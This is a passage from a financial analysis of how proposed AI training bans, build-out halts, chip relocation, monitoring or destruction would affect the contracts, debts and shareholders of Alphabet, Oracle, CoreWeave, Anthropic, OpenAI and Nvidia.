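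Oracle's releases don't include a figure for servers, but its capex allows a rough comparison. Over the last five reported quarters, Alphabet spent $184 billion on capex, about 1.1 years of operating income at the latest quarter's rate. Oracle spent about $84 billion, or just over three years of its operating income. Both totals include some buildings, and customers' prepayments covered part of Oracle's.

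### Luria's argument

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, thinks the hyperscalers might benefit from a slowdown. Roytburg (2026) interviewed him in September for *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, after the heads of several frontier labs had called for slower development. Luria argues that if AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop and "just digest what they have". Revenue from their existing data centres would continue while capex fell, so cash flow would rise. Firms that sell to them, such as Nvidia, would lose out.

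Luria's precedent is Amazon, which built too many warehouses during the pandemic and then cut back. Its free cash flow rose from −$11.6 billion in 2022 to $36.8 billion in 2023, but only about $10 billion of that improvement came from lower capex. The other $38 billion came from higher operating cash flow. The precedent therefore supports Luria's argument only if a company's existing assets keep earning, and preferably earn more, which for AI chips depends on the rule.

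A **build-out halt** is the case Luria has in mind. If Alphabet had halved its capex last quarter and nothing else had changed, its free cash flow would have been about $17 billion instead of −$9.1 billion. Luria doubts that the companies would slow down voluntarily, because he thinks either all of them race or all of them agree to stop. A binding treaty would remove that obstacle by stopping them together.

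Oracle would find it harder. In its last fiscal year, its operations brought in an average of $8 billion a quarter. At that rate, Oracle would have to cut its present capex by about 70% to break even, before paying any dividends or debts.

A halt would also leave Oracle unable to deliver much of its backlog. Its finance chief expects about half of that backlog to become revenue within 36 months, or roughly $110 billion a year. Oracle's infrastructure business brings in about $30 billion a year, so most of the expected revenue must come from data centres it has yet to fill with chips. Alphabet is in a better position. In June it expected to recognise just over half of its backlog within 24 months, or about $130 billion a year, and Google Cloud's revenue is already running at $123 billion a year. Alphabet could probably deliver a good part of those orders with the machines it has, though other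 customers are using some of them. But its backlog also includes TPU systems that it has agreed to sell outright, mostly in 2027, and it would still have to get those manufactured.

Alphabet's existing purchase commitments put it in a difficult position. They rose from $707 billion in June to $924.4 billion in September, according to Rijo's report on the October filing. The June filing describes most of them as long-term supply agreements, which generally run through 2030. If Alphabet paid the September total evenly until then, it would owe more than $200 billion a year, compared with planned capex of $300 billion in 2027. Not all of this would be capex, because some of the money is for electricity, video rights and parts for TPUs that Alphabet will sell. Still, much of the spending that Luria expects to disappear is already under contract. Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of leases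 that have not started, mostly for data centres.

Whether Alphabet would have to pay its suppliers depends on the form of the halt. If governments banned the production of AI chips, suppliers could not deliver them, and Alphabet would have a good argument for not paying. If production stayed legal but Alphabet had no use for more chips, it would probably have to pay or negotiate its way out. The stricter rule might therefore cost the buyer less and leave suppliers with more of the loss.

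The gain in cash would also be temporary, because chips wear out and an owner that never replaces them ends up with nothing to rent out. Reported profit might even fall at first, as equipment now awaiting installation came into use and started to depreciate.

If chips are monitored in place, Luria's argument is weaker, because chips that once trained models would have to generate revenue from work that remains legal. Alphabet decides how its chips are used, so if DeepMind had to stop its largest training runs, Google could give the chips to cloud customers or use them for its own products. Oracle needs a tenant, and although it might hold OpenAI to its contract, OpenAI would be paying for capacity that it could no longer use for its main purpose while unable to sell the better models it had planned.

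Demand for running existing models might be strong enough to fill the gap. Oracle reported that customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips in the last quarter, and it says demand for both training and inference is growing faster than supply. But a large share of the world's chips was then being used for research and training. If a ban moved all of those chips to inference at once, rents would probably fall, and the 20% premium on old chips would be a poor guide to what they could earn. How far rents fell would depend mainly on whether purchases of new chips stopped at the same time. Without new supply, growing use of existing models could absorb the surplus within a year or two.

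Few of the hyperscalers' chips would have to move under a relocation rule, so Luria's argument would be largely unaffected. The companies might even earn money from the rule, since owners of small clusters would need secure buildings with enough power, and the hyperscalers have many of them. It is unclear how much room they could offer, because they are already short of space for their own chips.

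If the chips were destroyed, the argument that capex would fall while income continued would fail completely, because the income would fall too. Alphabet would still have a weakened advertising business, and its debts are small enough for that business to carry. Oracle would have to pay its staff, the interest on its debt and the rent on empty data centres from about $12 billion a quarter of revenue from software and other businesses. Neither company could deliver the AI services in its backlog.

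Alphabet would also face claims for other companies' losses. By September it had guaranteed $98.5 billion of obligations for data centres and power equipment owned by others. It must pay some of these obligations if the data centres' tenants do not, and tenants whose chips a government had just destroyed would have little reason, and perhaps no money, to keep paying rent.

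## Neoclouds: CoreWeave

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, earns nearly all of its revenue by renting out AI chips, and it bought most of those chips with borrowed money. If a new rule idled the chips, CoreWeave would have almost no other income, whereas Oracle would still have its software business.

### How the business works

CoreWeave tries to line up a paying customer before it buys chips. In CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, management describes the policy as "never outrun our contracts". A typical deal runs as follows:

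1. A customer signs a take-or-pay contract for several years of computing power, and may pay part of the price in advance.
2. CoreWeave leases a building with enough electricity and orders the chips. It borrows most of the money, often through a loan that it draws in instalments as it buys equipment.
3. It installs the chips, the customer accepts the service, and the rent begins.
4. The rent pays for electricity, the building, interest and the gradual repayment of the loan.
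5. If the chips still work once the loan is repaid, most of what they earn from then on belongs to shareholders.

Lenders accept this arrangement largely because of the contract, since several years of fixed payments from a solvent customer are fairly easy to lend against, while used chips are uncertain collateral. The business can fail at any step between signing the contract and repaying the last of the loan, and each rule could disrupt a different step.

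### The accounts

CoreWeave's revenue in the quarter to September 2026 was 168% higher than a year earlier, but the company still lost money. Most of the table's figures for that quarter come from Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026), and the net loss comes from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) takes the backlog from the company's results release and the customer payments from its quarterly filing. The last three rows are three months older and come from CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026).

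| CoreWeave | Amount | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion | July to September 2026 |
| Operating income | $0.21 billion | July to September 2026 |
| Interest | $0.85 billion | July to September 2026 |
| Net loss | $0.71 billion | July to September 2026 |
| Capex | $14.5 billion | July to September 2026 |
| Contract backlog | $132.5 billion | 30 September 2026 |
| Debt | $46.9 billion | 30 September 2026 |
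| Customer payments for future service | $10.0 billion | 30 September 2026 |
| Property and equipment | $46.7 billion | 30 June 2026 |
| Operating lease liabilities | $16.3 billion | 30 June 2026 |
| Shareholders' equity | $5.0 billion | 30 June 2026 |

CoreWeave's interest expense was four times its operating income. Management expects even adjusted operating income, which leaves out share-based pay, to stay below interest in the last quarter of the year. An analyst quoted by Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, calls the company "a structurally challenged business".

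CoreWeave can still pay its interest, because its largest cost is depreciation, which uses no cash in the quarter. Between April and June it earned $1.51 billion before depreciation, interest and tax, and owed $640 million of interest. But its operations don't bring in enough cash to pay for its growth. In the September quarter they brought in $2.0 billion, all of it accounted for by customers' advance payments, while the company spent $9.4 billion on equipment. It borrowed most of the difference, and its debt rose by almost $12 billion in three months.

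The backlog equals nine years of revenue at the current rate, mainly because CoreWeave has not yet switched on much of what it has sold. It has contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power and is using just over 1.7.

*Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that two customers accounted for 30% and 24% of CoreWeave's revenue in the September quarter. A year earlier a single customer accounted for 67%, so CoreWeave has become less dependent on any one customer. CoreWeave does not name the two customers in the filing, but it has announced large contracts with OpenAI and Meta. Meta could pay for unused chips out of its advertising profits for years, while OpenAI relies on investors' money and on selling better models.

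### What would break under each rule

Under **monitoring in place**, CoreWeave could keep delivering its service, so its customers would still owe rent, but they might be unable or unwilling to pay. If the customer that provides 24% of its revenue stopped paying, CoreWeave would lose about $880 million a quarter, slightly more than its interest bill.

CoreWeave could rent the chips to someone else, and would have had no trouble doing so in the September quarter. Management told analysts that prices had risen by about 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Two older generations of Nvidia chips cost 30% to 50% more to rent than three months before. But those prices come from a shortage, which a training ban could end just when CoreWeave needed new customers.

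Some of its contracts may also be weaker than the term "take-or-pay" suggests. Sean notes that during the same quarter, CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of customers' advance payments to a different line of its accounts because those customers could now cancel their contracts.

A **build-out halt** would interrupt purchases of new chips. Chips already running would keep earning revenue, and CoreWeave would save most of its capex, which it expects to reach $37–39 billion in 2026. But it would lose a large part of its backlog. If its current customers kept paying at the September rate for another four years, they would pay about $59 billion, less than half of what CoreWeave has under contract. Most of the rest presumably depends on chips it has yet to install.

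Losing those orders would be less painful than it sounds, since CoreWeave would not have to buy the chips either. It would lose the profit it had hoped to make on them. The more serious problem is the money already committed. Customers who had paid in advance for capacity that never arrived would want refunds. CoreWeave would also owe rent on buildings with nothing in them. In November 2025 Fortune (2025) put its future payments on leases that had not yet begun at $34 billion. Some of those leases have started since then, but the company has also signed new ones. (Nvidia has guaranteed some leases for its cloud partners, which would move part of a loss like this to the chipmaker.)

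Refinancing would be harder as well. At the end of June, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of debt due within a year, or about $1.9 billion a quarter. Its earnings before depreciation in the June quarter, minus interest, left less than $900 million for repayment. Revenue has grown a lot since then, which narrows the gap, but CoreWeave probably still needs lenders to renew some of its loans. They would be less willing to do that if the company had stopped growing.

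**Relocation** would disrupt CoreWeave's supply of computing to its customers. At the end of 2025 the company had 850 megawatts of capacity in 43 data centres, or about 20 megawatts each. By Epoch AI's count of its chips, the average site held around 18,000 H100-equivalents. The MIRI agreement makes a move compulsory for sites with fewer than 1,000, and a site can become a monitored facility at 10,000. The average is well above the first threshold but not very far above the second. If some sites are much larger than average, many others must have fewer than 10,000. Those sites would be at risk of relocation if inspectors could not secure them or if states decided to consolidate further.

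If CoreWeave had to move a tenth of its chips, it would lose about $366 million of revenue a quarter while they were switched off. That is nearly as much as the $379 million of adjusted operating income it earned from its entire fleet in the September quarter. It would save some electricity, but it would still owe interest on the chips and, unless the landlord released it, rent on the old building.

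A take-or-pay contract offers little protection while chips are being moved, because it obliges the customer to pay only for a service that is available. CoreWeave already reduces its expected revenue by its estimated losses from late delivery and from credits to customers for poor service. A government order might excuse CoreWeave from paying damages for a delay, but it is much less likely to oblige the customer to pay for the months when the chips were in transit.

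**Destruction** of the chips would end the rent, but CoreWeave would still owe the debt. Lenders can claim $41.6 billion of the $46.9 billion from CoreWeave as a whole, so the company could not settle that debt by handing over the remains of one data centre.

CoreWeave's shareholders might lose everything even if a government paid the full book value of the chips. In its June accounts, CoreWeave valued its right to use leased buildings at $16.6 billion. If nobody needed buildings for AI chips any more, most of that value would disappear, but CoreWeave would still owe the rent. The loss could be more than three times the shareholders' equity of $5.0 billion.

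### When shareholders are wiped out

Shareholders lose everything once the loss equals their stake. There are two reasonable ways to measure that stake.

The first is book equity, which is the value of everything in the accounts minus everything the company owes. At the end of June this was $5.0 billion, and property and equipment came to $46.7 billion:

**5.0 ÷ 46.7 ≈ 11%**

If CoreWeave's equipment were worth 11% less than its book value and nothing else changed, book equity would be zero. A new chip depreciated over six years loses that much in eight months. The margin has probably shrunk since June. Adding the September quarter's capex and subtracting depreciation gives equipment of roughly $60 billion, while the quarter's net loss reduced equity to about $4.3 billion. Unless CoreWeave sold a lot of new shares, the margin is now about 7%.

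A company can keep operating with negative book equity as long as it pays its bills, and investors value CoreWeave at far more than its book equity. InTickers' *CoreWeave, Inc. (CRWV) Stock Analysis* gives a share price of $56.60 in mid-November. With about 551 million shares, the average for the June quarter, CoreWeave's stock was worth $31 billion, six times its book equity. The difference is mostly profit that investors expect from contracts CoreWeave has yet to fulfil. At market value, a loss of $31 billion would wipe out shareholders, which is about half the estimated $60 billion of equipment.

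If CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog is paid on average three years from now, and investors discount future money by 10% a year, it is worth about $100 billion today. If customers negotiated lower rents and CoreWeave's costs did not change, a 5% cut would cost as much as the company's book equity, and a 31% cut as much as its market value.

| Measure of the shareholders' stake | Size | Fall in equipment value that wipes it out | Cut in contracted rent that wipes it out |
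|---|---|---|---|
| Book equity, June 2026 | $5.0 billion | 11% | 5% |
| Market value, mid-November 2026 | $31 billion | about 50% | 31% |

The market-value row is the better guide to what investors would lose, and the book-value row shows how small a loss CoreWeave's accounts could absorb. Both rows are rough estimates. The last column applies only to rent cuts on chips that CoreWeave still buys and runs. If a customer cancels an order before CoreWeave buys the chips, CoreWeave loses the revenue but also avoids most of the cost.

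These numbers are not extreme for a training ban. If all of CoreWeave's customers bargained their rent down by a third, as the customer did in the example of the $100 chip, CoreWeave would lose slightly more than the market value of its shares. Destroying its chips without compensation would cost it about twice that value, before counting lost profit.

Any further loss falls on lenders. Holders of CoreWeave's unsecured and convertible bonds would generally lose before lenders with a direct claim on the chips and contracts. The company raised more than $10 billion from such bonds in the June quarter alone.

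### Nebius, IREN and Nscale

Other neoclouds have the same basic business but different weak points. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, got 33% of its September-quarter revenue from one customer, which makes it slightly more dependent on its largest customer than CoreWeave. IREN, a former bitcoin miner, has a backlog of $20.3 billion, mostly leases. It owns its main sites, so if its chips were moved out it would owe less rent on empty buildings, but it would still own the buildings. Nscale, a younger British company, is still building much of the capacity it has sold. All three count Microsoft as an important customer, and Microsoft has reportedly tightened its oversight of some of their projects, which suggests it already worries about late or faulty delivery even without a treaty. A customer that follows construction closely would also know early if relocation was going to cause a delay, and could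 start looking for a way out of the contract.

### Why some neoclouds might come through intact

Strong customers might not be able to use a new rule to pay less, though everything so far assumes that customers would. If CoreWeave's two largest customers are companies like Meta and Microsoft, they would probably have to keep paying if the chips were monitored in place, and the loss would stay with them. Many customers are also paying more in advance. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits over the three months after its November results, according to Global Data Center Hub, and more than $3 billion of that relates to equipment already in operation. A customer that has paid for next year's service has less to gain by leaving.

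A halt to the build-out could help a neocloud whose chips are already installed and rented out, because rents might keep rising as they did in the September quarter. Neoclouds that have finished building and have modest debts would gain most. CoreWeave is still in the middle of a very large expansion, so it would gain on its existing chips and lose on its unfinished sites.

Monitored facilities would also need operators, and neoclouds already run data centres for other companies. CoreWeave has contracts for about 2.9 gigawatts of power that it is not yet using. At the density of its existing sites, that could support more than 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which is probably more than the total in all the small clusters that would have to move under the MIRI agreement. But most of this capacity is not ready, and only finished buildings would be of much use under a 120-day deadline. CoreWeave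 expected to have just over 1.85 gigawatts running by the end of 2026, only slightly more than in September. More than 1.3 gigawatts of its contracted power is also outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain.

Hosting someone else's chips also earns much less than renting out one's own. Hosting would suit a new company because it wouldn't have to borrow to buy chips, but CoreWeave would still have to repay $46.9 billion it has already borrowed, mostly for chips whose rents might be falling.

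## Frontier labs: Anthropic's compute contracts

Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and owned almost none of them. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the far larger amount it spent on compute and infrastructure. A fall in the value of chips would therefore barely reduce the value of Anthropic's own assets. Its losses would come from its contracts to rent other companies' chips and from the models it could no longer train.

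Those contracts became public when Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

### How much Anthropic owes

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the October version of the S-1, including $389.9 billion from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI). With chip leases, its total is as much as $750 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion, while *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range of $542–567 billion.

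These totals differ partly because leases and purchases of cloud services are recorded separately in the accounts. At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. It later signed or amended agreements worth about another $245 billion. Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus's measures overlap, so adding them gives the wrong total. Forlini's range also includes an estimated $125–150 billion for Google chips between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of obligations.

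Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in October and filled it in a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $895.4 billion of purchases and leases from the first amendment. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $900.9 billion from the second amendment, which is the best figure for everything Anthropic has signed. About $70.7 billion of that total falls due in the year after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

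Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, and it had about $131 billion on hand, enough to cover a little over a quarter of the $475 billion. It has since raised $91.6 billion from the public share sale in November and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, most of them its suppliers (Anthropic, 2026). Before fees and any spending since September, that brings its funds to about $250 billion, still only a little over a quarter of the $900.9 billion.

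Anthropic's customers have promised it much less money than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. That is less than two months of sales at the rate of the September quarter, when revenue reached $16.96 billion.

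### Which contracts Anthropic can leave

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out Anthropic's contract terms with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The SpaceX terms come from Forlini and from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The analyst Nick Patience describes the position of two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, in a note from the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

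| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | As with Google; Anthropic can cancel only after an uncured material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | No cancellation except for Microsoft's breach, or for blocks of capacity it has not delivered |
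| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | | Depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | | Anthropic may leave, because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site |

An uncured material breach is a serious failure to perform that the supplier does not fix in the time allowed. The six contracts total about $476 billion. The $276 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft is hard to get out of, but the other $200 billion is easier.

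Of Anthropic's total commitments, $213.8 billion either carries termination rights that Anthropic could use now or depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet. Only about $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first year, so these terms offer Anthropic little relief early on.

Anthropic's longest commitments are for power. Some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, with take-or-pay payments and no cap on the fuel costs it must cover, while its equipment leases from Broadcom run for five years. If a government destroyed the chips, the power plant could still supply electricity, so its owner would have a good case for payment long after the chip leases had ended.

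### If payment is still due

If chips were monitored in place, Google and Amazon could still supply working chips, so none of their exits in the table would apply. The full contracts may have a clause covering changes in the law, as many large supply contracts do, and a court might have to interpret it. Without one, Anthropic would probably have to keep paying.

How long Anthropic's money lasted would depend on its revenue. The table below starts from $250 billion at the end of September 2026 and spreads the payments due after the first year evenly to the end of 2030, at about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's non-computing costs ran at about $23 billion a year in the September quarter, excluding a one-off charge for donations. The calculation ignores tax and interest and assumes that Anthropic raises no more money and exits none of its contracts.

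| Revenue after a training ban | Money runs out | Unpaid by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at $68 billion a year | Late 2030 | $10 billion |
| Falls to $34 billion a year | Mid-2029 | $154 billion |
| None, and no costs except computing | Spring 2029 | $202 billion |

If revenue held steady, Anthropic could pay nearly everything due this decade, but it would still owe another $449 billion after that. Its shareholders would bear the whole loss until the money ran out, and suppliers would bear any further loss. The suppliers would recover part of the unpaid amounts if they could rent the chips to someone else, but a training ban would leave other labs with spare capacity too.

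Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it can still meet its obligations if sales disappoint. A ban might be harder to survive than slow growth, because it could reduce every lab's demand for rented compute at the same time. Anthropic would then earn little from subletting its surplus, even if its contracts allowed it.

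Anthropic and its suppliers would probably renegotiate before Anthropic ran out of money. Anthropic could threaten to fail, and a supplier might accept lower payments to keep a large customer in business. Some suppliers could also lose money as shareholders or lenders if Anthropic failed. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom bought shares in November's private sale. Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion of financing for Anthropic's infrastructure, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion.

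### If the contracts lapse

If a government destroyed the chips or ordered suppliers to switch them off, the suppliers would have nothing to deliver. Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel capacity it has not received. Amazon's position is less clear, but it might be unable to collect the minimum payment for chips it could not supply.

Suppliers would then lose the income at once. Sean calculates that the minimum payments, spread evenly over each contract, are worth $16.5 billion a year to Google, $11.0 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft. The payments to Google equal about 13% of its annual cloud revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Anthropic's commitment to Google equals about a fifth of Alphabet's contract backlog, a figure that provides some of the detail missing from Alphabet's own accounts. Anthropic's contract with Amazon equals about 19% of the backlog of Amazon's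 cloud business.

SpaceX could lose Anthropic's payments even if its chips were still running. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is delivered, but could leave on 90 days' notice. The MIRI agreement would give states 120 days to consolidate their chips, so Anthropic could end the contracts before the deadline. Cape Fear Advisors thinks Anthropic would drop SpaceX first even without a ban, because SpaceX's capacity costs more than long-term capacity. Bloomberg has reported that Anthropic is the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the September quarter.

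If the contracts lapsed, Anthropic's shareholders would keep most of the $250 billion, much of which would go to suppliers if the contracts were binding. The wording of a few contracts could therefore shift more than $200 billion from one group of investors to another, though some companies, such as Google, belong to both.

A build-out halt would produce some of each outcome. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the September quarter. At that rate it would spend about $168 billion by the end of 2030, far less than the $451.6 billion it has promised to pay. Most of the difference must be for capacity it does not yet use, much of which does not yet exist. As with Alphabet's supply agreements, those payments would probably lapse if governments banned chip production and stay due if production remained legal.

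Anthropic has kept some flexibility through a newer arrangement called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and places them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. It secures the buildings early and commits to most of the chips later. A halt could leave it with leases on buildings without chips, but it would not have ordered all of the chips.

### What existing models could still earn

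Anthropic would still have its existing Claude models under a training ban, but what it could earn from them would depend on how much computing power the rule left available.

| Rule | Payments to suppliers | Sales of existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring in place | Probably still due | Continue, with more chips free to serve customers |
| Relocation | Still due, except while chips are in transit | Continue with little interruption |
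| Build-out halt | Due for installed chips; for new ones, depends on whether suppliers can deliver | Continue, limited by the number of installed chips |
| Destruction | Probably lapse, apart from some power contracts | Stop |

Monitoring chips in place would free many of them from research. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, about a quarter of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense. Most of the rest presumably went to research and training. Demand for Claude also seems to exceed supply. A November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, found that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT and 32% of those using Google's Gemini.

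If Anthropic gave those customers more computing power, its revenue might rise for a while, but probably not in proportion, because prices would fall as other labs moved their research chips to the same work.

The effect on customer loyalty is harder to predict. Customers who can leave at short notice are dangerous when a competitor may release a better model next month. A ban that bound every lab would remove much of that danger. It would also remove the main reason to pay extra for Claude over time, since cheaper models could be made to run more efficiently until they were good enough for the same work. (The MIRI agreement would still allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, so labs could make modest improvements.)

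Relocation would matter less to Anthropic than to a neocloud. Its largest suppliers run sites far above the size at which a move is compulsory. Anthropic also has software that distributes work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, so losing one site for a few months would reduce its capacity without stopping the service. If the build-out were halted but training were not banned, Anthropic could still train new models on the chips already installed, but it would then have fewer to serve customers.

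### The value of models not yet trained

Investors have paid for much more than the current models. The November share price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Earlier in the year, the research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the valuation at the time, $965 billion, already required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. Anthropic would have to multiply its September-quarter revenue five to seven times to reach that, and it's hard to see how it could do so with the models of 2026.

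Anthropic's existing business can be roughly valued without the growth it hopes for. Suppose all contracts for unneeded computing power lapse and revenue stays at $68 billion a year. If serving customers costs 15% of revenue, as Kahn's figures imply for the first half, and other costs stay at $23 billion, Anthropic would earn about $35 billion a year before tax. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth about $133 billion today if it lasts five years and $350 billion if it lasts forever. Adding the $250 billion of cash gives a company worth roughly $380–600 billion.

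On these assumptions, $0.9–1.1 trillion of the share-sale valuation depends on growth and on models that Anthropic has not trained. That is more than the total it has promised its suppliers, but it is expected profit, some of which might never have been earned. The estimate also values the existing models generously, because it assumes that Anthropic would owe nothing more under its contracts and would keep all its customers. If Anthropic still had to pay, the contracts could use up both its cash and its annual profit, leaving shareholders with very little.

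Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports the same conclusion. He thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A training ban would forbid much of that plan. If the ban also stopped the rivals, Anthropic would lose the growth but would be in less danger of falling behind, so a treaty would hurt it less than pausing alone.

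### Regulation as a risk in the prospectus

Anthropic lists regulation among the risks to its business. It also says that some suppliers must meet conditions, including regulatory approvals, before their contracts begin, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Those approvals are probably permits for buildings and power plants, but they show that Anthropic's lawyers wrote some contracts with government refusal in mind, at least for capacity not yet built.

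The November amendment added a warning that Anthropic expects it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which Rijo describes as a possible trigger for extra safety rules. Investors therefore knew before they bought that new restrictions might come from the company as well as from governments. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would slow down much on its own, because he reads the prospectus as saying it would do so only if the rest of the industry did too.

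Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This would make it harder for shareholders to argue that the directors had wronged them by accepting a limit on training.

### OpenAI

OpenAI filed for a share sale on 8 June 2026, a week after Anthropic, according to PitchBook. A month later, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, mentioned reports that OpenAI had postponed the sale until 2027. Outsiders therefore know its contracts mostly from its suppliers. OpenAI accounts for roughly $280 billion of Microsoft's backlog, and its contract with Oracle is reportedly worth $300 billion, for a total of about $580 billion with the two suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave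 a much larger total of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but that seems to have included preliminary deals.

Anthropic's case suggests that suppliers' disclosures don't show all of a lab's compute commitments. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted little more than half of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic later reported in its prospectus. Some of the gap comes from newer contracts, but Cape Fear Advisors had noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, never appeared as separate lines in those suppliers' accounts. The $580 billion figure for OpenAI is probably too low for similar reasons, though it also includes some payments that OpenAI has since made.

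OpenAI also seems to have lost more than Anthropic. Augment Pulse repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $7 billion on revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (a margin of around −122%). Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion in the same quarter. The OpenAI figures are unaudited and may be defined differently from Anthropic's, and both companies have changed a lot since then.

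If OpenAI still spends much more than it earns, it would need new money sooner than Anthropic, and investors might not provide any after a training ban. Binding contracts would then protect its suppliers for less time. More of the loss would soon reach Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI's payments, and Nvidia, which has guaranteed obligations for an OpenAI campus in Ohio.

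## Chipmakers: Nvidia's orders, supplier commitments and guarantees

Customers have already paid for most of the Nvidia chips now running, so they would bear the first losses if a rule limited the use of those chips or required their destruction. Nvidia would lose money on chips it has yet to sell. The loss could exceed its expected profit, because Nvidia has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for parts and guaranteed some of its customers' rent.

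For the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion, both at least double the year-earlier figures. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, puts data centres at about 93% of sales, which leaves roughly $8.2 billion for everything else. At the company's average margin, those other sales would produce about $6 billion of gross profit a quarter, less than its $9.2 billion of operating expenses. Nvidia has no other business large enough to support it if AI spending collapsed, whereas Alphabet could rely on advertising revenue.

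### What customers have ordered

Nvidia's managers describe expected demand, but the company does not publish a backlog of chip orders comparable to Oracle's or CoreWeave's contract backlog. On the November 2025 earnings call, they said they had "visibility" into $500 billion of revenue from Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin, from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Nvidia looks set to beat that figure. Its data-centre revenue for the seven quarters to October 2026 was about $465 billion, though some of that came from older chips. But "visibility" can include customers' plans as well as signed orders, and a customer that changes its plans may owe nothing.

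The latest forecasts have the same weakness. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in August that revenue would grow by about 70% in the fiscal year ending January 2028. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) notes that supply limited this forecast and that customers' own forecasts pointed to faster growth. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Kress, by then also interim chief executive, raised the forecast to 75% in November. That implies revenue of about $740 billion, up from roughly $424 billion this fiscal year.

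Some of this demand is under contract. Nvidia mentions large, multi-quarter agreements with certain customers but does not disclose their total value or what a customer would owe for cancelling. If cancelling cost little, most of the loss from a build-out halt would fall first on Nvidia, while higher charges would shift more of it to buyers such as Microsoft and Oracle.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

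Nvidia's own purchases are much better documented. A supply commitment is a purchase that a chipmaker has promised its suppliers it will make. The first two figures in the table come from Fortune (2026), the next two from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the last from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

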